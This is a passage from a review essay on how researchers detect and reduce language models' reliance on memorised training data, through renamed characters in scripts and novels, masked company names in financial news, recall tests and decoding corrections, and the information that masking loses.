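| Find mentions of the criminal in *CSI* | 50.1 → 32.9 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 |
| Choose a character's personality trait | 56.0 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 |

Every score fell. The largest drop was 46.2 points, for GPT-4o on guessing speakers, although the abstract gives it as 45.2. Jiang and Ferraro take these drops as evidence that the models had been recalling the scripts word for word.

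I think much of the drop in the first row is due to lost information. In that task, the model sees a scene without speaker labels and has to match each line to a character. It can do this from what it knows about Sheldon's personality, as a regular viewer would, without remembering the script. But once Sheldon is renamed Jie Zhang, the model has little to connect the new name with any line unless another character says that name.

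Jiang and Ferraro tried to replace the missing information with short descriptions of the characters, but these made little difference. The descriptions were much thinner than a viewer's knowledge. Chandler, for example, was described as witty, self-deprecating and anxious. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points on the *Friends* questions, which can be answered from the dialogue, and this fits the explanation.

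Three people also answered 100 questions with the original names and then again with the new ones. Of the two who had never watched the series, one gained 0.9 points in accuracy and the other lost 2.7. The third, who knew the series, lost 7.2 points, which could mean that people also rely on what they remember about characters. Three people are too few to establish this, and practice could have hidden part of the loss because they answered the same questions twice. The figures are also uncertain, because the paper's main text gives the largest change as 2.2 points.

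The new names may have changed some characters' apparent gender as well as their identities. Jiang and Ferraro state that the names from another culture kept the characters' gender. Yet in their list of replacements, Monica becomes Bojing, which the appendix labels a gender swap. When they asked GPT-4 to describe Bojing, it used "he". If the rest of a scene still calls the character "she", the text contradicts itself.

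The renaming covered only the main characters. One scene from *The Big Bang Theory* mentions "Koothrappali", and that name alone could identify the series if it stayed in the text.

Asking the models not to rely on memory had a smaller effect than changing the names. When Jiang and Ferraro told GPT-4o to judge by relationships, events and personality instead of recalling who said each line, its accuracy with the original names fell from 78 to about 70 per cent.

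### Polite insults with two sets of pseudonyms

*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* describes a more careful renaming experiment from October 2026, which uses scenes from the Chinese television drama *Empresses in the Palace*. In one scene, a consort congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant within "a handful of days". Everyone present knows the emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the kind words hint that the child isn't his. The models had to choose what a speaker really meant, what a listener concluded, or whether a remark was polite, falsely polite or openly rude.

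The researchers made two complete sets of pseudonyms and replaced every name, nickname and title that contained a name. They left the dialogue, ranks and relationships intact. The final test had 508 questions from 170 scenes.

| Per cent correct | Original names | Set A | Set B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, the base model | 36.22 | 32.09 | 32.87 | −3.74 |
| Qwen3-8B after special training | 63.39 | 64.17 | 63.98 | +0.69 |
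| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.81 | 56.69 | 59.84 | −3.54 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.50 | 52.36 | 52.95 | −3.84 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 67.91 | 58.07 | 58.27 | −9.74 |

The base model and the three larger comparison models lost between 3.54 and 9.74 points when the characters were renamed, and their ranking changed. Qwen3.8-Max was about six points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro with the original names, but the two were almost level with the pseudonyms. If the benchmark had used only the original names, Qwen3.8-Max would have seemed clearly better at reading hidden hostility.

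The second set of pseudonyms was useful mainly for DeepSeek, whose accuracy appeared to drop by 5.1 points with set A and by 2.0 with set B. For the other models, the two sets gave results within one point of each other.

The specially trained model had learned from expert interpretations of scenes from the same drama, with the original names. Its accuracy didn't fall when the characters were renamed, which suggests that the pseudonyms themselves were not hard to follow. But its training may have covered some of the episodes used in the renamed questions. The researchers kept the training episodes out of a separate hidden test set, but the renamed questions came from the public set. Since the dialogue was unchanged, the model could have recognised familiar lines despite the new names.

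### How plot, dialogue and style identify a renamed story

For the same reason, the drops in that experiment measure how much the models depended on the names, and not how much they used everything they knew about the drama. A famous scene contains many other clues, just as a news report with the company's name removed may still describe its best-known product. Here are some of the clues that would remain in "A Case of Identity" if Sherlock Holmes and the other characters had new names:

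| Clue | In the story | How to remove it | What the change could cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Baker Street, Fenchurch Street | Rename them too | Clues about the period and setting |
| Dialogue and wording | Holmes's remarks by the fire at the start | Reword or translate the text | Hints that depend on exact phrasing |
| Plot | Small defects in typed letters help to expose the culprit | Change the evidence | The reasoning that leads to the culprit |
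| Style | A Victorian narrator describing a detective at work | Rewrite the story in another style | Tone, and what it implies about the characters |

Each change makes the story harder to recognise but also less like the original. Changing the typewriter evidence could even make the mystery impossible to solve. Checking whether the model recognises the story is therefore more practical than removing every identifying detail.

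A model that fails to name the source of a story may still recall how the plot ends or remember a line of dialogue, so one question cannot test for everything it knows about the story.

### Five tests of whether a model knows a story

*ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model plays the characters of a story from a point 50 to 70 per cent of the way through, so that researchers can compare the result with the author's ending. A model that had memorised the ending could repeat it, so the researchers used five tests to find stories that were unfamiliar to the models.

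Zhang and colleagues selected 20 English stories published in magazines in 2026 and 20 unpublished Chinese drama scripts. They ran the tests on six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and kept a story only if they found no sign that any of the models knew it.

| Test | What the model receives | What it has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | The first 300 words | The name of the work |
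| Name cloze | A 50-word passage with one name hidden | The name |
| Continuation | 60 words of the story | The exact words that follow |
| Ending | The title and a summary of the opening situation | How the story ends |
| Title | The title, author and place of publication | What it knows about the story |

A model can answer correctly without remembering the text, so the researchers reviewed every suspicious result by hand. Some hidden names were easy to guess, and the researchers replaced one story because any model could guess its names. Scene headings, which the drama scripts repeat at every scene, also led to correct answers. The researchers did not count a correctly predicted ending as evidence of memory if it followed the conventions of the genre. This rule is reasonable, but someone has to judge which endings are conventional. Detective stories pose the same difficulty, because a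 model might name the right culprit in a mystery it has never seen if the plot follows a familiar pattern.

In a renaming experiment, the first three tests would be useful on both the original and the renamed text. Stories that pass all five tests could serve as the unfamiliar comparison group that WHODUNIT and *Beyond Math* lack.

The models still influenced these unfamiliar stories in ways that did not depend on remembering them. The central conflict was resolved in 39 of the 40 originals, but only seven of the 240 versions the models played ended with a goal achieved. The characters tended to wait and avoid irreversible actions, so conflicts stayed unresolved.

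To see how much of this came from the models, Zhang and colleagues removed a character's description and asked the model to make the character's decisions again. Another model, acting as judge, found that the description still supported the new choice in about three-quarters of 2,824 cases. A character can therefore seem faithful to the text even when the model would have acted much the same way without the description. Similarly, a model may write a plausible next scene for a renamed novel without recognising the book or drawing much on the character.

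### Biblical echoes in Cormac McCarthy

Literary scholars have written about many famous passages, so it is hard to tell whether a model is interpreting a passage or repeating a published interpretation. Cameron (2026), in *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'*, tested for this in Cormac McCarthy's novels, which contain many echoes of the King James Bible. The test was part of a larger project that used language models to look for these echoes in all twelve novels.

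Cameron gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 thirteen short passages and asked them to identify any literary or biblical allusions. The prompt did not mention McCarthy or the King James Bible. Some were imitations of McCarthy that another language model had written minutes earlier, so no scholar could have discussed them. Four of these imitations contained phrases adapted from the Bible, and three did not.

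| Passages | Number | Result across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, with published commentary on the allusion | 3 | 6 out of 9 |
| McCarthy, with no commentary that Cameron could find | 3 | 7.5 out of 9 |
| New imitations with biblical phrases | 4 | 12 out of 12 |
| New imitations without biblical phrases | 3 | One tentative false alarm in 9 answers |

An answer that named the right source but expressed doubt counted as half. I calculated these totals from the results for individual passages. Cameron's summary table gives lower scores for the second group, totaling 5.5, which would put it slightly below the first group.

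The models had the most trouble with a passage that scholars have discussed widely. In *The Road*, the clocks stop at 1:17, which some critics connect with Revelation 1:17. GPT-5 and Claude missed the connection, and Gemini mentioned it only with doubt. Cameron argues that if the models had relied on remembered scholarship, they should have found this connection easily and done worst on the new imitations. Instead, they did better on the imitations than on this passage.

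The perfect score on the imitations shows that the models could find biblical echoes without any commentary to recall, but they may still have relied on commentary when reading the real novels. The imitations may also have been easier, because they used recognisable phrases from well-known verses, whereas the connection in *The Road* depends on reading a time as a chapter and verse. Thirteen passages, each run once per model, are too few to separate these explanations.

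The imitations without biblical phrases control for style. All three models commented on features such as the archaic vocabulary and long chains of clauses, but they rarely invented an allusion because of them. Researchers who rename the characters in a novel could likewise add new passages in the author's style to check whether the style alone makes a model bring in facts from the author's books.

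Finding an allusion always requires some stored knowledge, because the text it refers to is not in the passage. One imitation turned the biblical saying that the hairs of a person's head are numbered into a statement about sparrows. GPT-5 identified both the verse and the change, which required stored knowledge of the original and a close reading of the new passage.

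## Company names in financial news

A headline contains fewer clues than a chapter of a novel, but it usually contains the most useful one, the company's name. Researchers can check a model's reading of financial news against how share prices moved afterward. They give the model old headlines, ask whether each one is good or bad for the company's shares, and calculate what an investor would have earned by trading on the answers. This test on past data, called a backtest, is misleading if the model learned in training what happened to the shares.

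Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, use the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow" to illustrate the problem. The headline is neutral because it only announces a date. But a model that remembers Google's poor results for that quarter might call it bad news, while one that remembers only that Google did well in 2019 might call it good news.

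The first mistake is an example of look-ahead bias, in which the model has specific knowledge of what followed the news. The second is an example of the distraction effect, in which general knowledge of the company interferes with the model's reading of the news. The distraction effect can also affect someone who trades on today's news, but look-ahead bias can't, because the model's training data can't include what happens afterward.

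### Headlines about "Blahblahblah"

Glasserman and Lin had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, rate headlines as good, bad or uncertain. Their simulated investor bought shares after good news, bet against them after bad news, and held each position for about a day. They ignored trading costs because they wanted to compare two sets of ratings, not design a real strategy.

For the second set, a program replaced the company's name with "Blahblahblah", along with any shortened names it found, such as "Costco" for Costco Wholesale Corporation, and abbreviations such as IBM. Because "iPhone" identifies Apple almost as well as its name does, the program also looked up up to 20 products and services for each company in a Google database and replaced those. Using other meaningless strings instead of "Blahblahblah" gave similar results.

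One collection of headlines came from the web and covered 6,723 companies with a median market value of $2.6 billion. The other came from the news agency Thomson Reuters and covered 678 members of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with a median market value of $56.7 billion. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021. The table shows average daily returns in basis points (hundredths of a per cent). The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the names made no difference.

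| Headlines | Original | Anonymised | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, up to September 2021 | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters, up to September 2021 | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Web, after September 2021 | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, after September 2021 | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

In the training period, the anonymised headlines earned more in both collections. This surprised Glasserman and Lin, who had expected the original names to help GPT-3.5 recall what happened next. They reasoned that the gap has two parts:

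> original return − anonymised return = look-ahead bias + distraction effect

For Thomson Reuters, the gap is 10.74 − 13.84 = −3.10 basis points. The paper's text gives the size of the gap as 4.37 because it mistakenly subtracts the standard deviations. Knowing the next day's return should only help, so look-ahead bias cannot be negative. The distraction effect must be harmful and larger than any look-ahead bias.

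The conclusion depends on Glasserman and Lin's broad definition of distraction, which covers every difference between the two sets of ratings except the effect of knowing what immediately followed. Distraction therefore includes any effect of the odd string itself and any loss of context that a careful reader would use.

A model's knowledge can also include events that happened months after the news was published. When Pfizer agreed to buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 rated the news as bad for Allergan. With Allergan's name replaced, it rated the news as good, and Allergan's shares rose 6 per cent. The deal collapsed six months later, and Glasserman and Lin suggest that GPT-3.5 had learned this in training. But the reason GPT-3.5 gave was that the deal might bring debt and integration problems, which are usually the buyer's, so it may have confused the two companies.

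### Large companies and overconfidence

Glasserman and Lin conclude that distraction is strongest for large companies, which probably appeared more often in GPT-3.5's training data. In the training period, anonymising the Thomson Reuters headlines made the predictive relationship between the ratings and returns about a third stronger. For the web headlines, the improvement was about 7 per cent and could easily be due to chance. This is indirect evidence about company size, because the two collections also differ in their sources.

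They attribute the harm to overconfidence. With the name visible, GPT-3.5 sometimes gave a definite rating where it would otherwise have answered "uncertain". In the web collection, wrong ratings that appeared only when the name was visible lost 242 basis points on average, while those that appeared only when it was hidden lost 97. But the first kind occurred in 1.7 per cent of headlines and the second in 20.5 per cent, so the second caused larger total losses. The explanation fits the Thomson Reuters headlines better, because mistakes that appeared only with the name visible were both more costly (138 basis points against 91) and more common (5.0 per cent of headlines against 1.6).

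GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so these returns don't show how a current model would perform. The distinction between look-ahead bias and distraction is still useful, as is the finding that the two can have opposite effects.

### Rewriting an article until a model cannot name the company

Telling a model to ignore what it knows is simpler than changing the text, but it is unreliable. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) gave GPT-4o a standing instruction to use no information from after 2010, then asked it for the growth rate of the American economy in past quarters. For quarters between 2010 and its real knowledge cutoff, 98 per cent of its answers were still on the correct side of 2.5 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for quarters after the cutoff. When the user's message repeated the restriction, GPT-4o declined to answer for 38 of the 51 quarters between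 2010 and the cutoff, but it was right about nine of the other 13.

Replacing names can fail too, because other clues remain. In the Allergan headline, the program replaced only the name of the company that GPT-3.5 was rating, so the text still contained "Pfizer" and the price of the deal. In a headline about Microsoft, it replaced "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but left the video game title *Halo Infinite*. Glasserman and Lin did not include a recognition check, so it is unclear how often GPT-3.5 could still identify the company.

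Entity neutering, which Engelberg and colleagues proposed in 2025, makes the recognition check part of the procedure:

1. A language model masks the terms that could identify the company.
2. It paraphrases the text.
3. An independent model tries to name the company. If it succeeds, the first model masks and paraphrases again.

Engelberg and colleagues applied this method to more than 500,000 financial news articles. ChatGPT and other models then named the right company no more often than they would by chance. Among the articles that the models could not identify, the original and neutered versions received the same sentiment rating more than 90 per cent of the time, and the two sets of ratings predicted returns about equally well.

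The procedure's success in hiding companies is partly built in, because it continues until a model fails to name the company. The failure of other models is more informative. Engelberg and colleagues also treat the difference in predictive power between the two versions as an upper limit on look-ahead bias. This would be true if the procedure removed only look-ahead bias. But if distraction lowers returns while look-ahead bias raises them, as Glasserman and Lin inferred, the two could partly or fully cancel out, and look-ahead bias could be larger than the difference suggests.

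### Recognising masked companies

Lopez-Lira and colleagues used entity neutering to mask the opening statements of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. They then asked GPT-4o to name the company. It identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and at least 85 per cent of the calls by each of four other large technology companies. Among the smallest third of companies, it identified 31 per cent.

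In one example, GPT-4o correctly named the furniture company Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year from a text with the names, numbers, places and dates removed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe the remaining language as generic, but it includes "design centers", "wholesale backlogs" and a mention of a change in the tax laws. Someone who knows the furniture business could use these details to narrow down the company and the date considerably.

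These results seem to contradict those of Engelberg and colleagues. Masking that continues until a model no longer recognises the company should not leave every Apple call recognisable. Either Lopez-Lira and colleagues did not repeat the masking until a model failed, or the model they used to check it was weaker than GPT-4o. Earnings calls are also longer than most news articles and contain more clues.

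News headlines gave GPT-4o less information. Lopez-Lira and colleagues put masked headlines into groups of at least ten, each about one company in one month. GPT-4o named the company for 70 per cent of the groups about the seven technology companies and 8 per cent of those about small and medium-sized companies.

Given a single headline, GPT-4o named the right company 7.5 per cent of the time for the largest tenth of companies. Lopez-Lira and colleagues compare this with 1.4 per cent for a random guess among the companies in that group. But some large companies generate far more news than others, and always naming the one with the most headlines would have been right 7.0 per cent of the time, so GPT-4o may have recognised very little. For smaller companies, its accuracy was also above random guessing but never reached 4 per cent.

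In a more drastic form of masking, GPT-4o first reduced each headline to one sentence of economic reasoning, which was then masked. "Amazon Launches Kindle in Mexico" became a statement that the firm could gain revenue from new consumers in "location x". GPT-4o still named Apple for 46 per cent of the sentences derived from Apple's headlines, but it named Nvidia for only 0.6 per cent of those derived from Nvidia's. The figure for Apple may be high partly because GPT-4o tends to guess Apple when it cannot identify the firm.

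### Choosing between four companies

Newer models recognise companies in masked news more often. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (November 2026) tested "decision models", which return probabilities for a set of possible answers instead of writing text. The input was a summary of a company's situation with up to six news items. A program replaced the company's name with "the company", people with "an executive" or "a person", and dates with words such as "recently". It removed all price movements but kept earnings, revenue and the company's own forecasts, because those figures are often the news itself.

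For the recognition check, the researchers took 400 masked summaries from July to September 2025 and asked each model to pick the right company from four of similar size in the same sector. The commercial models picked correctly in 62 to 74 per cent of cases, and an open model called Laya in 32 per cent.

Blind guessing among four options would be right 25 per cent of the time, but Dehkordi and colleagues use a baseline of 28 per cent. Companies with more news are more likely to be the subject of a summary, so choosing the company with the most news would beat blind guessing, even without reading the text. If the other three companies had been chosen at random, this strategy would have been right 36 per cent of the time. Dehkordi and colleagues reduced this advantage by choosing companies with a similar amount of news. The single-headline test of Lopez-Lira and colleagues would have benefited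 from a similar control.

The methods differ in what they hide and in how the researchers checked the result:

| Method | Hidden | Left in the text | Recognition afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Blahblahblah" | The company's name and products | Other companies, figures and wording | Not tested |
| Entity neutering by Engelberg and colleagues | Identifying terms, with the text paraphrased until a model fails | The general meaning | About chance |
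| Entity neutering as used by Lopez-Lira and colleagues | Names, numbers, places and dates | Business terms and descriptions | 70% for seven technology companies, from a month of headlines |
| Masking by Dehkordi and colleagues | Names, people, dates and price movements | Earnings, revenue and company forecasts | 62–74% for commercial models, from four options |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because choosing from four companies is much easier than naming one without options. But a company's figures and the details of its business can still identify it after its name is removed. This is a problem for systems such as BlindTrade (*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?*, 2026), which replaces the names of companies, subsidiaries and products, much as Glasserman and Lin did, before its models score the news.

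Data without news text are easier to mask. *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), a benchmark for trading programs, replaces share symbols and dates with labels that change from one run to the next. When ten models tried to identify the originals, none recovered both the symbol and the date more than 1.5 per cent of the time. But a model could still benefit from identifying just one, which is easier than identifying both.

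### Recognising a company is not the same as knowing what happened to it

A model can identify a company from news it has never seen. GPT-4o named the company for 21 per cent of the monthly groups of headlines from before its knowledge cutoff and 29 per cent of those from after it. The later sample had only 133 groups, so the increase may be due to chance. But GPT-4o can't have learned the outcomes of news that appeared after its training, so it must have recognised these companies from general knowledge. If a model recognises a company, distraction is possible, and so is look-ahead bias if the news is old enough, but recognition alone doesn't show that either one changed the forecast.

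Dehkordi and colleagues tested this by giving the same news, with and without masking, to d1-ultra, the model that was best at recognising companies. They measured how well its forecasts ranked each day's share price movements, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect ranking. The score was 0.026 with masking and 0.029 without, so revealing the names hardly helped. However, d1-ultra had identified the company in 74 per cent of the masked cases. If it could already identify the company from masked news, revealing the name would make little difference even if memory affected its forecasts.

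Laya is a better comparison because it recognised few of the companies. Its forecasts matched price movements before the market opened but not afterwards, a weaker version of the pattern in the commercial models. This suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on recognition. Dehkordi and colleagues note that none of their results is a direct test of memorisation.

As with renamed stories, a failed recognition check is inconclusive. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model that can't name the company may still work out its industry or the state of the economy at the time, and may remember how similar companies fared. As evidence, they report that GPT-4o identified consumer companies from the masked one-sentence summaries 62 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice between five industry groups. But it did worse than random for technology, health and manufacturing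 companies, so it may just have answered "consumer" too often. Their general argument doesn't depend on this result.

The date can also be a clue. In *Fake Date Tests* (2026), models forecast the economy from the same statistics with either the real date or a false one. When given the real date, all the models made lower forecasts from the November 2008 statistics and higher growth forecasts from the May 2021 statistics. They may have drawn on training data about the recession and the recovery that followed. But a forecaster in November 2008 would have known that a financial crisis had begun, so the false date may have removed legitimate information too.

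### Asking for the outcome without the news

A more direct approach is to ask the model what happened and give it no news at all. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name, its share symbol and a date. They asked whether the share price rose or fell that day, and told the model to answer "unknown" if it did not recall. They then added up the probabilities of the two definite answers:

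> recall = P(up) + P(down)

The value is near 1 when the model was almost certain to give a definite answer and near 0 when it would almost always answer "unknown". For the photography company Kodak on 29 July 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99 per cent. The day before, Kodak had announced a large government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs, and on the 29th its shares rose by as much as 318 per cent.

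A definite answer could still be a guess, so Gao and colleagues compared the answers with actual returns. The model's leaning towards "up" or "down" predicted the return in the half of cases with the highest recall, but not in the other half. Recall also fell almost to zero for dates in 2024, after the model's knowledge cutoff in December 2023. This fall is weaker evidence on its own, because a model could also have learned to answer "unknown" about any date after its cutoff.

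The second step checks whether this memory affects forecasts based on news. The researchers had the same model rate 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1). They then estimated how the next day's return depended on the rating and on recall:

> return = 0.141 × rating + 0.162 × rating × recall + other terms

A good rating goes with a return 0.141 percentage points higher than a neutral rating does when recall is 0, and 0.141 + 0.162 = 0.303 points higher when recall is 1. The ratings therefore predicted returns much better on days that the model seemed to remember. Gao and colleagues argue that recall should have made no difference if the model had rated the headlines using only their text.

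Dramatic events receive more coverage, so a model is more likely to remember them. But they also move share prices more, so a correct reading of the headline would predict a larger return even without any memory of the outcome. These two possible explanations are hard to separate in the Kodak example. The headline began "Kodak Triples on Loan", so the model could have rated it as good news without remembering what happened the next day.

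Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis on headlines from 2024 and found that the extra effect of recall was no longer statistically significant, which they present as confirmation. But recall was close to zero for every 2024 headline, so there was almost no variation from which to detect an effect. The ratings still predicted returns in 2024. A one-step better rating went with a return 0.436 points higher, compared with 0.21 points on average for 2012 to 2023. This shows that the model could make useful forecasts without knowing the outcome. It doesn't show that the model had improved, because the headlines and market conditions were different.

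In a second application, the model used earnings calls to predict how much companies would invest two quarters later. These predictions were also more accurate when recall was higher, although the evidence was weaker.

Unlike a substitution test, the recall-based test leaves the news unchanged, so it loses no information and does not depend on successfully hiding the company. It needs the probabilities of the model's answers, which some commercial services provide. It also detects only look-ahead bias. A model with a generally favourable view of Google could misread every headline about it without remembering any particular day. I think researchers should therefore use the substitution test to check whether the name changes the model's reading, and the recall-based test to check whether the model remembers the outcome.

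### Subtracting what the model remembers

Researchers have also tried to remove look-ahead bias while the model is producing its answer. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) introduces FinCAD, a version of context-aware decoding, which compares a model's output with and without a document. FinCAD runs the model once with the financial data and once with only the company, the date and a prompt designed to bring out the model's memories. It then reduces the influence of those memories on the answer.

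The strength of FinCAD's correction depends on the company and the date. If a model's confidence that Nvidia's shares rose is the same for every date, it probably reflects a general tendency to favor Nvidia, and FinCAD corrects it little. If the confidence varies from date to date, the model may have memorized particular price movements, and FinCAD corrects more on dates when the confidence is higher than usual for that company. The method is therefore meant to reduce look-ahead bias while leaving general tendencies to favor or disfavor companies alone, including those that cause distraction.

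Li and colleagues tested FinCAD on trading decisions based on price summaries, not news. For 2010 to 2020, it reduced the returns of the model Qwen2.5-14B by an average of 45 per cent across five large companies, and those of Phi-4-14B by 19 per cent. For 2025, after both models' training, the returns hardly changed. A correction for memory should produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that memory caused the lost returns. For Phi-4, FinCAD made no correction in 2025, so the unchanged returns don't show that the correction is harmless when active.

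Li and colleagues also ranked 11 models by their performance from 2010 to 2020 and compared that ranking with the one for 2025. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.78 without correction and 0.85 with FinCAD. Replacing company names and ticker symbols with placeholders lowered it to 0.55. But the 2025 test used the real names, so the placeholders may have changed the task as well as hidden the company. They ran each condition only once and present the correlations as descriptive.

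Like context-aware decoding, FinCAD needs the model's full word probabilities. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the largest current models. In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, Merchant and Levy propose a related method that adjusts a large model's output using two smaller models, one trained on the information to forget and the other on the information to keep.

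## Earnings calls with names and numbers masked

If a failing retailer announces that it is laying off 10,000 people, worse is probably to come, but the same announcement from a profitable technology firm may just mean higher profits. If a researcher replaces both names with FIRM_1, the two announcements become identical, and a model has no basis for interpreting them differently. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Anonymization and Information Loss* that masking can change a model's answer even when the model has memorised nothing about what happened next.

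Masking a name or number also removes context that a careful reader would use, which they call information loss. Telling the retailer from the technology firm takes stored knowledge, but an investor reading the announcement that day would have had it too. Look-ahead bias comes from knowing what happened afterwards. A fair test on past data should exclude only that later knowledge, but masking can also remove what the investor knew at the time.

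Masking numbers has a similar effect. Wu and colleagues give the example of an annual income of $10 million, which would be terrible for Apple but could be excellent for a company that had never made a profit. After masking, both cases would read "FIRM_1's annual income is NUMBER_1".

### Predicting downgrades after the knowledge cutoff

To measure information loss separately from look-ahead bias, Wu and colleagues needed texts whose outcomes the model could not have learned. They used 2,488 transcripts of earnings calls from November 2023 to December 2024, all after GPT-4o-mini's stated knowledge cutoff of October 2023. For each call, the model estimated the probability that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit within twelve months, meaning that S&P would judge the company less likely to repay its debts. The researchers compared these estimates with the actual downgrades.

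The model read each call in its original form and in two masked forms. For the first, a name-recognition program replaced names, dates and figures with labels such as ORG_1, so rigidly that "annual report" in an Apple call became "DATE_2 report". The second was a version of entity neutering, limited to three rounds of masking and paraphrasing by GPT-4o-mini.

The table shows how much the probability of a downgrade rose when the score rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between calls. The figures are adjusted for the company's finances, its industry and the quarter.

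| Text the model read | Rise in downgrade probability | Companies GPT-4o-mini could still name |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.1 points | – |
| Masked by the program | 4.7 points | 67% |
| Masked and paraphrased by GPT-4o-mini | 4.9 points | 9% |

Both kinds of masking weakened the prediction by a fifth or slightly more. When Wu and colleagues used the original score and a masked score together, the masked score did not detectably improve the prediction.

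The two methods reduced performance by about the same amount, although one hid the companies far better. If the drop came mainly from not knowing which company was speaking, it should have been smaller with the program's version, because the model could still recognise most of the companies. Much of the drop may therefore come from losing other details in the text.

The design depends on the cutoff date being right. This version of GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024, eight months after the first calls in the sample, so its training data could include some early downgrades, though probably not many.

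### A formula for the loss

Wu and colleagues describe the relationship between the two scores with a simple equation:

> A = ρR + u

R is the score from the original text and A is the score from the masked text. Both are standardised to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. ρ (rho) is the correlation between them, and u is the part of the masked score that does not vary with the original score.

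The main assumption is that u contains no information about the outcome. In that case, the masked score can predict downgrades only through what it shares with the original score. With β for the slope, the change in the outcome that goes with a one-unit change in the score:

> slope for the masked score = ρ × β
>
> variance explained by the masked score = ρ² × variance explained by the original

Suppose the original score has a slope of 0.5, explains 25 per cent of the variance in the outcome, and has a correlation of 0.8 with the masked score. The masked score then has a slope of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and explains 0.64 × 25 = 16 per cent of the variance. There is no memorisation in this example, but a researcher who saw the drop might blame memorisation for it.

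The measured correlation was about 0.91, so the formula predicts a slope about 9 per cent lower. The actual slopes were 20 to 23 per cent lower. The adjustments for industry and finances, which the formula leaves out, may explain part of the difference. Masking may also remove details that matter more than average for downgrades. A high correlation between original and masked scores therefore doesn't guarantee that little has been lost.

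### Which details mattered most

To find out which details the model needed, Wu and colleagues left one category in the transcripts and had the program mask everything else.

| Left in the text | Rise in downgrade probability | Occurrences per call |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, including dates | 5.8 points | 325 |
| Agents: people, organisations and nationalities | 5.8 points | 197 |
| Places | 4.9 points | 31 |
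| Products, events and other names | 5.1 points | 18 |
| None of these | 4.7 points | 0 |
| All of these | 6.1 points | 571 |

Restoring either numbers or agents alone recovered most of the loss. But these categories are by far the most common, so the table doesn't show that a typical number matters more than a typical product name. The two gains also overlap, since their sum exceeds the whole loss.

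Leaving the numbers in is useful in practice because it recovers most of the predictive power without naming the company, although the figures can still help a model identify it.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Wu and colleagues studied how well the model's reading of calls explained share price movements. They reported that original and masked scores differed more for smaller and less widely known companies. They suggest that the model has less training data about these companies and so relies more on the names and figures in the text. The result also suggests that the information lost through masking is not mainly stored knowledge about the company. If it were, masking should change the scores most for famous companies, about which the model has the most training data.

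### Changed evidence and changed interpretation

Masking could weaken a prediction in two ways. The model might base its judgement on different passages, which Wu and colleagues call evidence displacement, or it might interpret the same passage differently, which they call interpretive distortion.

To separate them, they had GPT-4o-mini assess each call on ten factors that S&P uses in its ratings, such as liquidity, competitive position and country risk. For each factor, the model gave a risk score and an exact quotation supporting it, or left both blank if it found no evidence. A program then compared the quotations from the original and masked versions, ignoring names, labels and numbers so they would not prevent a match.

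The number of factors with evidence fell by only about 4 per cent overall, but by 46 per cent for country risk when the program did the masking. Masking replaces a country's name with a label such as GPE_1, which makes its risks hard to judge. Other factors had about as many quotations as before, but many of the quotations were different. For competitive position, only 34 per cent of the original quotations remained after the program's masking. Masking may not have caused all of these changes, because a model can also pick a different passage when it reads the same text twice.

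When both versions had evidence for a factor, the model also usually gave the masked version a higher risk score. For cash flow, capital structure, financial policy and liquidity, the program's masking raised the average score by three to four percentage points.

Wu and colleagues then calculated how much of the lost predictive power came from each change. The answer depends on which change comes first, so they averaged the results from both orders. Suppose the original scores explain 10 per cent of the variance in downgrades. Changing only the evidence lowers this to 7 per cent, changing only the interpretation lowers it to 6 per cent, and changing both lowers it to 5 per cent.

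| Change | Cost if it comes first | Cost if it comes second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 10 − 7 = 3 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 2 |
| Interpretation | 10 − 6 = 4 | 7 − 5 = 2 | 3 |

The averages add up to the full loss of 5 points, with 40 per cent from changed evidence and 60 per cent from changed interpretation. The real results were similar. With the program's masking, changed evidence accounted for 40.6 per cent of the loss and changed interpretation for 59.4 per cent. With entity neutering, the shares were 41.3 and 58.7 per cent.

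These shares are less precise than they look, because they divide up a small drop, from about 22.6 to 21.8 per cent of the variance, and a slightly different sample could change them considerably. The result still matters for anyone who checks a masked text by looking at which passages the model cites. The model can cite the right passage but misjudge it because a figure or name is missing.

### Other models and tasks

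Wu and colleagues repeated the downgrade test with GPT-4o and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering. They also had all three models rate how good or bad each call was for the company's value, and compared the ratings with how the share price moved when the call became public. The table gives the percentage of variance explained, including the part due to the company's finances and other background variables.

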